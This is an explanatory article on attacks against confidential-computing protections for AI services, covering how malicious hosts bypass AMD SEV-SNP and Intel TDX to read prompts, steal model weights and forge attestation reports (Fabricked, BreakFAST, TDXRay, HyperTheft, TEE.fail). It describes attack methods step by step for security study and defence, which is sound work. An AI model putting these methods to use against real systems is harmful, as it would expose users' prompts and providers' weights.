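A host that can read a confidential guest's private memory doesn't need to attack the GPU, because that memory already holds the prompts and the GPU session keys. AMD protects the memory with encryption and the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page. *FABRICKED*, a 2026 study by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde at ETH Zurich, showed that a malicious host could prevent the table from being set up properly. The host could then read and change a guest's memory using only software.

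### How a write can miss main memory

AMD builds each server processor from several small chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. The fabric routes each read or write request by its address. The address may belong to main memory or to the registers and memory of a device such as a network or graphics card, which software also accesses through ordinary addresses. The fabric therefore has separate routing rules for memory and for devices.

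The security processor, which sets up SEV-SNP and signs attestation reports, is also attached to the fabric. It is a small Arm core that runs firmware signed by AMD, and it starts before the main cores. It appears to write the memory rules itself, and nothing that runs later can change them. The main cores then run the BIOS, which comes from the motherboard's maker and writes the device rules, because it has information about which devices are on the board. When it finishes, the BIOS is supposed to have the security processor lock the device rules too.

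AMD tells customers that they don't have to trust the BIOS. Schlüter and colleagues installed a modified BIOS that never requested the lock. The security processor started SEV-SNP without checking for the lock, so the hypervisor could still change the device rules after the server had booted.

This matters because device rules can also affect the security processor's access to main memory. The fabric checks only the memory rules when a main core requests an address in main memory, but it checks the device rules first when the security processor requests the same address. A device rule that overlaps main memory therefore captures the security processor's requests but not the main cores'. The researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or a design choice. AMD's published firmware code marks these requests as meant for main memory, which suggests a bug.

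### A table that guards itself

SEV-SNP starts when the hypervisor asks the security processor to fill in the Reverse Map Table. The table is in main memory, and until that moment the hypervisor can write to it freely. Some entries cover the memory that holds the table itself, and once the security processor has filled those in, the hypervisor can no longer edit the table.

In Fabricked, the hypervisor adds a device rule that routes the table's addresses to where no device responds. The security processor writes its entries, the fabric discards them, and start-up finishes without an error. The table keeps its earlier contents, which are either zeros or values the hypervisor chose. The hypervisor then restores the normal routing. SEV-SNP appears to be running, but the hypervisor can rewrite the table at any time.

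The guest's memory is still encrypted at this point, so the researchers targeted the guest context page, where the security processor keeps each guest's settings and the digest of its launch software. One setting is a debug bit. If it is on, the security processor will decrypt any of the guest's memory for the hypervisor. Customers leave it off in production, and the attestation report shows whether it is on.

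The context page is encrypted too, but only the Reverse Map Table protects it from tampering. With the table under its control, the hypervisor can overwrite the 16-byte block that contains the debug bit. It can't choose what the new ciphertext will decrypt to, but the result is effectively random, so the bit has an even chance of coming out as 1. If it doesn't, the hypervisor tries again. The chance of success within *n* tries is:

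1 − (1/2)ⁿ

The chance of success reaches 99.9% after ten tries. In 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and never needed more than 21 tries. Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate, which is fair if retries are allowed. The guest cannot detect the failed tries, and it has already passed attestation by then, so nothing prompts it to check the setting again.

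Schlüter and colleagues did not attack an AI service, but a hypervisor using their attack against one could read prompts after the guest decrypted the HTTPS traffic, and weights while the guest was loading them. It could also change the guest's software to send copies elsewhere.

The researchers also forged attestation. They started a harmless guest, copied the encrypted digest from its context page, and pasted it into the context page of a malicious guest. Memory encryption is deterministic, so the old ciphertext decrypts correctly as long as the page sits at the same physical address and the host has not restarted. In every attempt, the security processor then signed a report that described the harmless software. The signature was real and the attestation key never left the chip, so the report would have given a model provider's key service no basis for withholding the key to the weights.

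### AMD's fix

Schlüter and colleagues ran the attack on an EPYC 9135, an AMD Zen 5 server processor. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they chose not to test on rented cloud servers, partly because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists firmware updates for all three generations, so owners of the older chips would be wise to assume they need the update.

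AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems inconsistent with the attack, which lets the hypervisor read the guest's memory.

AMD describes the cause as a missing check on the lock, and its advisory mentions only the lock. The researchers had recommended adding that check. They had also recommended that the fabric send the security processor's memory requests to memory regardless of the device rules, but they could not say whether this would require new chips.

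### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

The ETH Zurich group has since broken SEV-SNP through the fabric in other ways, and it calls these attacks interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA. On its XCA website, the group traces them to a change in which components AMD trusts. On an ordinary server, AMD trusts the BIOS and the hypervisor to configure the fabric. SEV-SNP no longer trusts them but leaves them much of that control, while the security processor still relies on its reads and writes reaching the right destination.

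*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) describes an attack that needs no modified BIOS. AMD's chips have eight privilege levels, with the security processor at the highest and the hypervisor at the lowest, so the chip refuses many of the hypervisor's attempts to change the chip's control registers. The attack turns the security processor into a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its powers.

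However, the hypervisor can start its own guest in debug mode and have the security processor copy data into it. It can also remap some control registers to addresses that overlap the guest's memory. The security processor then writes the data to those registers instead of the guest's memory, with its full privileges.

The researchers used this to switch off the check that stops devices from accessing guests' private memory. They then used an ordinary graphics card, a GeForce RTX 3080, to alter the victim's context page, with the same results as in Fabricked. In 100,000 trials, turning on debug mode took 3.2 milliseconds on average and never failed. The attack worked on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD (2026) issued two vulnerability entries, with severity scores of 8.5 and 5.9, and warned that the more serious one might let an attacker run code on the security processor.

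XCA's *Staleus* describes a third attack. Recent data often exists only in the main cores' caches, and the fabric normally makes sure that the security processor gets the latest copy. A malicious hypervisor could turn this off, without redirecting anything, so that the security processor reads outdated data from main memory. The group reports that the attack always succeeds. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says it depends on a race condition, meaning the attacker has to get the timing exactly right. The two accounts conflict, although an attacker who can retry often enough will usually win the race.

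Mior, published at the ACM CCS conference in 2026, again targeted the step in which the security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attackers sent the security processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled, which was a graphics card according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team believes that the security processor reads its values back to check them, and that a card with its own memory can return them correctly. Start-up therefore finished normally while part of the real table stayed empty.

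The researchers then used debug mode to read and write a guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also forged attestation. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even a guest's encrypted memory. The team tested only Zen 5 but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. It says Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked and unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers the wider platform firmware in December.

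An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), exploited weak protection of the table during the same start-up step. It involved no rerouting and worked on all three generations. Given how many flaws have been found around this step, another would not be surprising.

Nobody has shown a similar attack on Intel TDX. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to try, but Intel does not document how it checks the BIOS's routing. They note that Google's Project Zero had reviewed TDX for attacks by a malicious BIOS and found no weakness, but had complained about missing specifications and source code. That review gives some reassurance, but a public design that outsiders had tried and failed to break would give much more.

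### Attacks through the processor core

A hypervisor can also corrupt a guest without altering the Reverse Map Table, because it shares processor cores with the guest. CacheWarp, which researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany disclosed in 2023, used an instruction that discards cached data before it reaches main memory. The guest then read the older value still in memory. If a program had just recorded that a password was wrong, the discarded write might leave behind a value that meant it was right. The table could not prevent this, because the stale value was in the correct page and belonged to the correct guest.

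*StackWarp*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, also from CISPA, describes an attack on the stack pointer, the register that marks the current position in the stack. The stack is the area of memory where a program keeps its local variables and the addresses to return to after each function. AMD's cores have a small unit, the stack engine, that helps track the stack pointer. By interfering with the stack engine, the hypervisor could shift the guest's stack pointer by an amount it chose, making the guest read the wrong variable or return to the wrong address.

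The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers used this method to bypass the password checks of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. They also ran their own code in the guest's kernel and recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. Programs commonly compute an RSA signature in two halves, one for each secret prime. If only one half is wrong, anyone with the public key can work out the primes from the faulty signature.

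For an AI service, code running in the guest's kernel is the worst of these, since the kernel can read everything the guest can. StackWarp exploits simultaneous multithreading, in which two threads share a core. A customer can forbid it in the guest's launch policy, which appears in the attestation report, but doing so reduces speed somewhat.

Neither attack gives the hypervisor a direct view of the guest's memory. *SKYFALL*, published the same week as Mior, does leak data directly by recovering a guest's register contents from traces left in a core's cache. Other leaks, such as those from memory access patterns, can occur without any flaw in access control.

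### What a firmware update protects

AMD has released fixes for all of these flaws, though Mior's were still arriving in December 2026. A customer who rents a guest VM has to rely on the operator to install them, and attestation is the only way to check that the operator has done so.

An AMD attestation report gives separate version numbers for the main trusted components: the security processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode (its updatable internal code). When AMD fixes a flaw, it usually publishes the minimum values that show the fix is installed. The customer, or a service acting for them, should refuse to send secrets to any machine that reports less. AMD gives these minimums, converted here from hexadecimal:

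| Processor series | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | SEV-SNP firmware 29, mitigation bit 4 | SEV-SNP firmware 29, mitigation bit 4 (for the less severe flaw, the only one listed) |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | SEV-SNP firmware 28 | Boot loader 12 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | SEV-SNP firmware 5 | Security processor's operating system 2 |

The fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST shipped in the same firmware packages, but on Zen 4 and Zen 5 they appear in different attestation fields. A customer who updated only the SEV-SNP minimum in response to Fabricked would have no proof that the machine was safe from BreakFAST. AMD lists no attestation value for Staleus, but its fix shipped in the same packages, so BreakFAST's minimums are probably a reasonable substitute.

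These attacks forge the report by replacing the digest of the guest's software. The report's version numbers are harder to fake, because old firmware cannot produce a newer version's attestation key. An attacker can therefore misrepresent what the guest is running on an unpatched machine, but should not be able to make the machine pass as patched.

The check works only once customers know which number to require. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD sent manufacturers fixes for Zen 5 after 115 days, Zen 3 after 121 days and Zen 4 after 134 days. It published the advisory on 14 April 2026, 254 days after the report. For the last 139 of those days, a Zen 5 fix existed but customers had no public reason to require it, so a dishonest operator could have kept the old firmware and still passed their checks.

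BreakFAST followed a similar course. The group reported it on 26 September 2025, AMD released the fixes 61 to 80 days later, and the details became public on 12 May 2026. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can patch it, even though a provider may be the attacker.

The period before discovery was longer. The Zen 5 chip in these tests went on sale in October 2024, more than a year before its fix. Zen 4 arrived in November 2022, so if BreakFAST's flaw was there from the start, it went unfixed for about three years. None of the researchers report that these attacks have been used outside the laboratory. But a guest cannot detect that someone has switched on debug mode, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no one has used them. Updating the server also doesn't undo earlier leaks, since a stolen copy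 of a model's weights keeps its value.

### Control of the firmware, or only of the hypervisor

How serious each attack is depends a good deal on who could carry it out.

| Attack | What the host corrupts | What the attacker must control | Fixes released | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The guest's stack pointer | Hypervisor | July and October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | The security processor's writes, which disappear | BIOS and hypervisor | November–December 2025 | April 2026 |
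| BreakFAST | The security processor's writes, which land in control registers | Hypervisor | November–December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Staleus | The security processor's view of memory, which goes out of date | Hypervisor | November–December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Mior | The security processor's reads and writes, which go to a device | BIOS, hypervisor and a PCIe device | SEV firmware August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

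A cloud provider can meet any of these requirements. Large providers often design their own motherboards and control the firmware, and every GPU server contains PCIe devices.

An intruder who has taken over a running hypervisor would still have to replace the BIOS and restart the server to use Fabricked or Mior. Many motherboards have a separate chip that allows only firmware signed by the vendor to start, so Schlüter and colleagues had to pick a board that accepted their modified version. This protection is useful against outsiders, but it does nothing against a vendor or provider who can sign the firmware. It also isn't part of SEV-SNP, so customers cannot use AMD's attestation to confirm that a server has it.

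BreakFAST, Staleus and StackWarp are the bigger worry with intruders because they require only control of the hypervisor. SecurityWeek says rogue employees and sophisticated intruders might use StackWarp, but considers real attacks unlikely. Taking control of a hypervisor is difficult, though flaws that could help an intruder do turn up. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes one that let researchers read 127 gigabytes of a cloud host's memory from inside a guest. Reading a host's memory does not amount to controlling its hypervisor, which an intruder would need for any of the attacks in the table.

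## TDXRay: reading prompts from memory access patterns

A hypervisor can also learn a guest's secrets without breaking any access control. Encryption hides the contents of the guest's memory, but the hypervisor still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the guest, so it can find out which addresses the guest uses and in what order. If those addresses depend on a secret, the hypervisor may be able to work out the secret.

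TDXRay, a tool built by Hornetz and colleagues, recovered users' prompts to language models running under Intel TDX from memory access patterns, without decrypting any of the confidential guest's memory. The attacker has to control the hypervisor but needs no modified BIOS, no access to the hardware and no accomplice inside the guest. TDXRay relies on features that work as Intel designed them, so customers have no patched version to look for in an attestation report.

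### Looking up "Hello World"

To turn a prompt into tokens, the serving program runs a tokenizer, which uses a table to look up the number for each piece of text. A modern vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of pieces, and searching them one by one would be slow, so the program divides them into several thousand short lists called buckets. It chooses the bucket for each piece with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any string into a number. To look up a piece, the program computes its bucket number and goes through that list until it finds a match.

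Hornetz and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Hello World", which the tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " World" (the space belongs to the second piece). "Hello" falls in bucket 2,813, which contains "PAINT", "Hello" and "USTR", in that order. The program checks "PAINT", then "Hello", where it stops and gets its number, 9,259. For " World", it goes to bucket 3,642 and checks " Gener" and "thereum" before it reaches " World", number 4,109.

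The entries in a bucket usually lie on different memory pages. The host can't read any of them, but it can see which pages the program touches and which 64-byte cache lines within each page. It can also see the program return to one particular page after every lookup, which marks where one lookup ends and the next begins. For "Hello World", the host's record looks like this, with letters in place of the page addresses:

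| Page touched | Entries that fit the touched cache lines | Buckets of those entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | "PAINT" | 2,813 |
| B | "Hello" or "fection" | 2,813 or 1,712 |
| Marker page | First lookup ends | |
| C | " Gener" or "ledge" | 3,642 or 5,214 |
| D | "thereum" | 3,642 |
| E | " World" or "PE" | 3,642 or 6,324 |
| Marker page | Second lookup ends | |

The program stops when it finds a match, so the last page before each marker should hold the piece the user typed. The touched lines on page B fit two entries, but a single lookup stays within one bucket. "PAINT" on page A shows that this bucket is 2,813, so the piece must be "Hello". The same reasoning identifies " World" on page E. The attacker can prepare all this in advance because the vocabulary and the hash function are public.

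### What the host measures

Intel had tried to prevent this kind of tracking. The hypervisor can't edit a TDX guest's page tables, and if it tries to read the guest's memory it gets a fixed pattern. Hornetz and colleagues found ways around both obstacles.

The host tracks which pages a guest uses through a function that Intel provides for managing guests. A hypervisor sometimes has to block part of a guest's memory briefly, for example when it moves a running guest to another server. If the guest touches a blocked page, the processor pauses the guest and gives the hypervisor the page's address. A malicious hypervisor can block every page of interest, unblock each one when the guest touches it, and block it again when the guest moves on. This gives the hypervisor an ordered list of the pages the guest used. Google reviewers pointed out this possibility in 2023, before they had any TDX hardware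 to test it on.

To track which cache lines the guest uses, the host tries to read the guest's memory. It always gets the same fixed pattern, but the read takes longer if the guest has used that line recently, because the processor has to do extra work. On one Xeon processor, a read took about 350 clock cycles for an untouched line and over 150 more for a line that the guest had read. The researchers also found a version that needs no timing. The host places the read inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. The processor cancels the transaction if the guest's data is in the core's nearest cache.

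This second method has very little noise. The researchers tested it on an old OpenSSL implementation of AES that specialists use as a benchmark because it is known to leak. The host recovered part of the key's first byte in all 1,000 runs, taking 89 milliseconds on average.

In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues had already used a cache attack to recover a full AES key from a TDX guest. They had also revived single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction, despite Intel's defence against it. But each step took 3.7 milliseconds, and a tokenizer executes so many instructions that its user would notice the delay. TDXRay interrupts the guest only when the guest moves between monitored pages, which makes the attack fast enough to use against a working chatbot.

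### Finding the table, then reading a prompt

Before the host can interpret any addresses, it has to find the tokenizer's table. Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. Its table for Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries on 2,175 pages. The pages end up at unpredictable places in the guest's memory, but each entry always has the same position within its page, so the attacker has to locate only one entry per page to know where the rest are.

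The attacker does this by sending the chatbot prompts that repeat a chosen piece of text and looking for a page that the guest touches correspondingly often. This took about 10 seconds per page:

2,175 pages × 10 seconds = 21,750 seconds ≈ 6 hours

The researchers located the pages with nearly perfect accuracy. An attacker has to do this only once each time the program starts, because the table stays in place until a restart. The six hours could also be shortened, since the researchers describe a way to test many pieces at once that would need roughly 120 prompts instead of the basic method's 4,000 or so. The attacker must be able to send prompts, but anyone can do that on a public service.

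After this preparation, the host can read another user's prompt from a single run. The record is harder to interpret than the "Hello World" example suggests. Sometimes a lookup touches only one page, so the host can't use earlier pages to identify the bucket and has to guess among the candidates. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that aren't in the vocabulary. Each of these lookups searches the whole bucket, and the host mistakes the last entry for a match.

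These false matches surround the prompt in the host's record, but the prompt is still readable because llama.cpp, after trying fragments, looks up the final pieces of each sentence or line in their original order. The researchers asked GPT-5 nano, a small commercial language model, to pick out the prompt from the record.

### How much of the prompt the host recovered

The main test used 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset. The researchers scored each recovered prompt by its edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the original:

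similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

A 40-character question with two wrong characters would therefore score 95%. In a second test, the researchers generated 500 fictitious customer profiles, each with a name, addresses, a US Social Security number and credit card details. They counted a success only if the exact item appeared in the host's record.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 (Google) |
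|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenize a question while the host watched | 62 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

The customer profiles are the more convincing test because they didn't involve GPT-5 nano, and a random card number can't be guessed from context. When GPT-5 nano cleaned up the garbled questions, it could have raised the scores through lucky guesses. The strict scoring also understates the danger in some cases. For Llama 3.2, the host often read the full stop in an abbreviation such as "Ave." as a slash, which counted as a failure even though the address was still usable.

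Other conditions also favoured the attacker. Both models had only 1 billion parameters and ran entirely on the processor, in a guest with a single core and 8 gigabytes of memory. The guest ran llama.cpp and handled one prompt at a time. In both tests, the researchers assumed that the host had already located the table.

The size of the model probably matters least, since the host watches the vocabulary table and doesn't need the weights. A busy server would be harder to attack. The hypervisor blocks a page for the whole guest, so when it reopens the page for one core, other cores can use it unobserved. Processing several prompts at once would therefore leave gaps in the record, and the study doesn't show how large. Other serving programs also arrange their tables differently, so an attacker would have to analyse each program.

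### What carries over to a GPU server

On a GPU server, the guest usually still tokenizes the prompt on the processor, so the host can observe the lookups before the GPU's protection begins. Hornetz and colleagues did not test a server with a GPU, but their method does not depend on where the model runs. They state on their website that GPU confidentiality offers no protection against the attack.

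Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the attack either, because companies often build private models by training a public one further, and they normally keep its vocabulary. A secret vocabulary designed from scratch would defeat the attack in its present form, but the researchers consider such vocabularies rare.

The model's answer may leak in a similar way. The GPU returns numbers, and the guest converts each one to text by looking it up in an array. In llama.cpp, each array entry takes up 40 bytes, less than a cache line, so an observer who sees one line accessed is left with more than one candidate. But some entries span two lines, and the researchers calculate that under ideal conditions the exact pattern of accessed lines would identify each entry, though they did not test this.

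A language model starts by looking up a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, found that programs for running models on personal computers often leave this step to the processor even when a GPU does the rest. Using an ordinary program on the same computer, they recovered a model's answers with 94.8% similarity and its prompts with 82.7%. They did not attack a confidential guest, and their method relied on memory that the spying program shared with the model. But Rauscher and colleagues showed that a hypervisor can carry out a related cache attack on TDX without shared memory. A confidential service that fetches embeddings on the processor would therefore be wise to assume that these lookups leak too. Fetching them on the GPU avoids this particular problem.

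TDXRay's methods are specific to Intel, and nobody in these studies recovered prompts from an AMD guest. This offers AMD's customers little reassurance, because the hypervisor on an AMD system sets the permissions on a guest's pages directly, so it can record page accesses without getting around restrictions like Intel's.

### Intel's reply and the price of following it

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Intel replied publicly in April 2026 that software inside the guest can prevent such attacks if its developers follow Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019), which predates TDX. It announced no change to TDX.

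Intel asks for software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Its *Software Security Guidance Glossary* defines an algorithm as data-oblivious if neither its sequence of steps nor its pattern of memory accesses depends on its input. The simplest oblivious tokenizer would read the entire table for every lookup. Faster, practical designs keep moving entries to new random locations, so an observer learns nothing from the locations a lookup touches. The messaging service Signal already uses such a structure to find which of a user's contacts have accounts.

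To measure the slowdown, Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's whole vocabulary into an existing oblivious table and looked up 100,000 pieces of text from Wikipedia. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds, because ordinary lookups are so fast. If a long prompt needed 10,000 lookups at 5 microseconds each, the user would wait an extra 50 milliseconds for an answer that may take several seconds to generate.

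Every entry in the oblivious table must also be the same size. Llama 3.2's longest piece takes up 128 bytes, but most are far shorter, so a designer can save memory by dropping the long ones. The table below shows that dropping them would matter little until the size limit becomes very tight.

| Maximum size of an entry | Share of the Wikipedia text's tokens left out |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.0002% |
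| 32 bytes | 0.0018% |
| 16 bytes | 0.045% |
| 8 bytes | 10.06% |

So Intel is right that software can close this leak with tolerable overhead, though the evidence has gaps. The researchers timed the oblivious table on a desktop processor, not in a working service under TDX, and they don't report repeating the attack against the table. They expect very long prompts to need a more efficient design. An oblivious table also hides only which entry the program looks up, so the host can presumably still count the lookups and roughly estimate the prompt's length.

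The larger difficulty with Intel's position is how much software it covers. A chatbot's tokenizer is only one of the programs that handle a prompt in plaintext. The code that turns answers back into text needs the same treatment, and so does any filter that searches prompts for forbidden words. Developers of encryption libraries have long written code this way, but their programs are small and the secrets are short. Few developers of language model software have had reason to learn how. Users can't check whether a service has done the work unless the company publishes its code and lets them match it to the digest in the attestation report.

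Hornetz and colleagues suggest that Intel let guests forbid the hypervisor to block their pages, since many guests never move between servers while running. The TDX module is software, so this might not require new chips. Preventing the cache measurements probably would require them, because the processor would have to keep the host's and the guest's versions of a cache line separate. In the meantime, a guest could watch its own performance counters for the unusual number of page faults and cache misses that TDXRay causes. The researchers did not test any of these defences.

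### Weights: HyperTheft and Ciphertext Hiding

Model weights don't leak through memory addresses as prompts do, because a conventional neural network goes through the same sequence of matrix calculations whatever its weights are. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore tried a different source, the encrypted memory of AMD guests.

At the time, a hypervisor on AMD hardware could read a guest's ciphertext. Because the encryption is deterministic, the hypervisor could tell when a program wrote the same value twice in a row to the same address. The weights produce no such repeats, because the program loads them only once. But a neural network also writes intermediate results to memory, and these can repeat. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and where the zeros recur depends partly on the weights.

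A record of these repeats contains far too little information to calculate millions of weights one by one, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network on models of their own, for which they had both the weights and the repeats. This network learned to turn a record of repeats into weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the original but is not an exact copy.

On image tasks with two categories, the substitutes were right 77% to 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. With ten categories, a simple substitute for one of the models was right only 68% to 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 91% and 94% when the researchers generated 21 substitutes and took a majority vote.

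All of these models were small by current standards. For the largest, an image model called a Vision Transformer, the researchers recovered only some layers and assumed the attacker already had the others. For the other models, they simulated the host's recordings because the tool they needed did not yet work with current SEV-SNP firmware. Park, Kong and colleagues (*DNN Latency Sequencing*, 2026) later recovered the number and type of layers of models in Intel SGX enclaves with 94% to 97% accuracy, but did not recover the weights.

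These results are far from enough to steal a large language model. On a GPU server, nearly all the intermediate values stay in the GPU's memory, where the hypervisor can't collect them. AES-GCM encrypts the data that does cross to the processor and hides repeated values.

AMD has since closed the route that HyperTheft used, at least on newer chips. It introduced Ciphertext Hiding, the feature that failed to stop Mior, with its Zen 5 processors. According to the Linux kernel's *KVM SEV-SNP CipherText Hiding support for 6.18*, a processor that tries to read a guest's encrypted memory gets a string of ones instead of the ciphertext. The operator has to turn the feature on, and the firmware and BIOS must support it.

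TDXRay doesn't need ciphertext, so it worked even though Intel's TDX already hid ciphertext in much the same way as AMD's Ciphertext Hiding. AMD's feature doesn't protect access patterns either. In its bulletin *SNPeek* (2026), about a toolkit for studying side channels on SEV-SNP, AMD presents the feature as its answer to visible ciphertext. For access patterns, AMD repeats its usual advice to developers, much as Intel does. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors but doesn't explain what they are.

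On older AMD chips, software has to prevent repeated ciphertexts. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before writing them to memory, since neural networks tolerate small errors. They also note that hiding ciphertext from software doesn't stop an interposer.

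## TEE.fail: a passive tap on the memory bus

A technician who can open a server and fit an interposer on the memory bus can collect the ciphertext that Intel and AMD now hide from the hypervisor. A passive interposer, or tap, reads the bus traffic without changing it. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik, LLC, disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which they used a tap to steal the key that an Intel server's attestation reports depend on.

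### What a tap picks up

The memory bus is the set of wires that carries commands, addresses and data between the processor and the memory modules. A tap shows when the processor reads or writes memory, which address it uses, and what ciphertext crosses the wires. It does not capture data that stays in the processor's caches.

Memory addresses travel over the bus unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used them to work out an enclave's memory access patterns. TDXRay collects the same kind of information through the hypervisor.

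TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption to recognise repeated values on the memory bus without decrypting them. It therefore doesn't need to break AES, whose 128-bit key is infeasible to guess. When Intel introduced Total Memory Encryption, on which TDX's encryption builds, it told customers that the feature would protect their credentials and encryption keys "on the external memory bus".

Equipment cost had been another reason not to worry about memory-bus taps. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate from Lee's group of about $170,000, but they built a tap for DDR5 memory for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. One version fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to Goodin (2025) in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

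### A dictionary with four entries

The researchers' main target was a private key used to create digital signatures with the ECDSA scheme. The signer picks a new secret number, *k*, for every signature. Anyone who learns one *k* and has the matching signature can calculate the private key.

For speed, signing software usually processes *k* a few bits at a time. It first builds a table with one entry for each value those bits can take, then looks up the entries it needs. With two bits at a time, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3.

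Suppose, to keep things simple, that the program passes every entry through the same 16-byte slot in memory, both when it fills the table and when it uses it. With invented ciphertexts, the tap records this:

| Stage | Ciphertexts in the slot | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the table | 3f…, a8…, 51…, c6… | These stand for entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the program always fills the table in that order |
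| Signing | 51…, a8…, c6…, 3f… | The program used entries 2, 1, 3 and 0 |

In binary, 2, 1, 3 and 0 are 10, 01, 11 and 00. Joined in order, they give 10011100, so *k* is 156. The observer never learns the values of the entries, which can be long, random-looking numbers. The method works because there are only four entries and the program handles each one again after the observer has labelled it.

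The private key *d* then follows from the standard ECDSA equation:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is a hash of the signed message, and *n* is a fixed public number. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. If *n* = 251, *h* = 100, *r* = 7, *s* = 231 and *k* = 156, then *s* × *k* − *h* is 35,936, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 251. The key is 42, because 7 × 42 = 294 = 251 + 43, which leaves the same remainder.

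Real keys are 256 bits long and real tables are usually bigger, but the principle is the same. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from a recording of one signing operation.

### From one signature to a forged report

Every Intel server that supports SGX or TDX has a provisioning certification key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine machine. An enclave signed by Intel uses the PCK to certify the attestation key, which signs the reports that customers check. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. The researchers recorded traffic on the memory bus while the enclave produced a single signature, and recovered the PCK from the recording.

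The tap covers only one memory channel, and a TDX server has at least eight memory modules with two channels each. The researchers therefore also modified the host's operating system so that the data they wanted went through the tapped channel and the enclave ran in step with their recording. A cloud operator already has this control over its servers, but a technician acting alone would have to work with an administrator or break into the host as well.

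With the PCK, the researchers could approve their own attestation key and use it to sign any report. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical software measurements and still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a review by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The server they took the key from was fully patched, so checking version numbers, which protects customers against Fabricked, does not stop this attack.

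Goodin says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual engineer puts it at about 15. Either would fit within a routine maintenance visit if the attacker has already prepared the host's software.

TEE.fail grew out of WireTap, which researchers from the same two universities had disclosed four weeks earlier. WireTap also used a passive tap costing under $1,000 and recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, but it worked on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers demonstrated it against four blockchain networks. They joined the test version of one, Secret Network, with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. TEE.fail extended the attack to newer servers, and Intel now lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

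### Why one key matters beyond one machine

Intel's certificate proves that a PCK belongs to a real Intel server, but not that a report signed under that key came from the server. After extracting the key, an attacker can remove the tap, copy the key to any computer, even one with another company's processor, and produce reports there.

An operator who already stores a company's encrypted model weights could use such a report to get the decryption key from the company's key service. Guarding other servers well would not prevent this, because the operator needs a key from only one machine that the service accepts.

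Chuang and colleagues tested a version of this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX guests. Without any TEE protection, they ran a chat interface for a language model and a programming notebook. Both applications passed Intel's and NVIDIA's checks. For NVIDIA's, the researchers used a report from a GPU in another computer. A user who ran every check correctly would have concluded that the chat was confidential, even though the operator could read every prompt.

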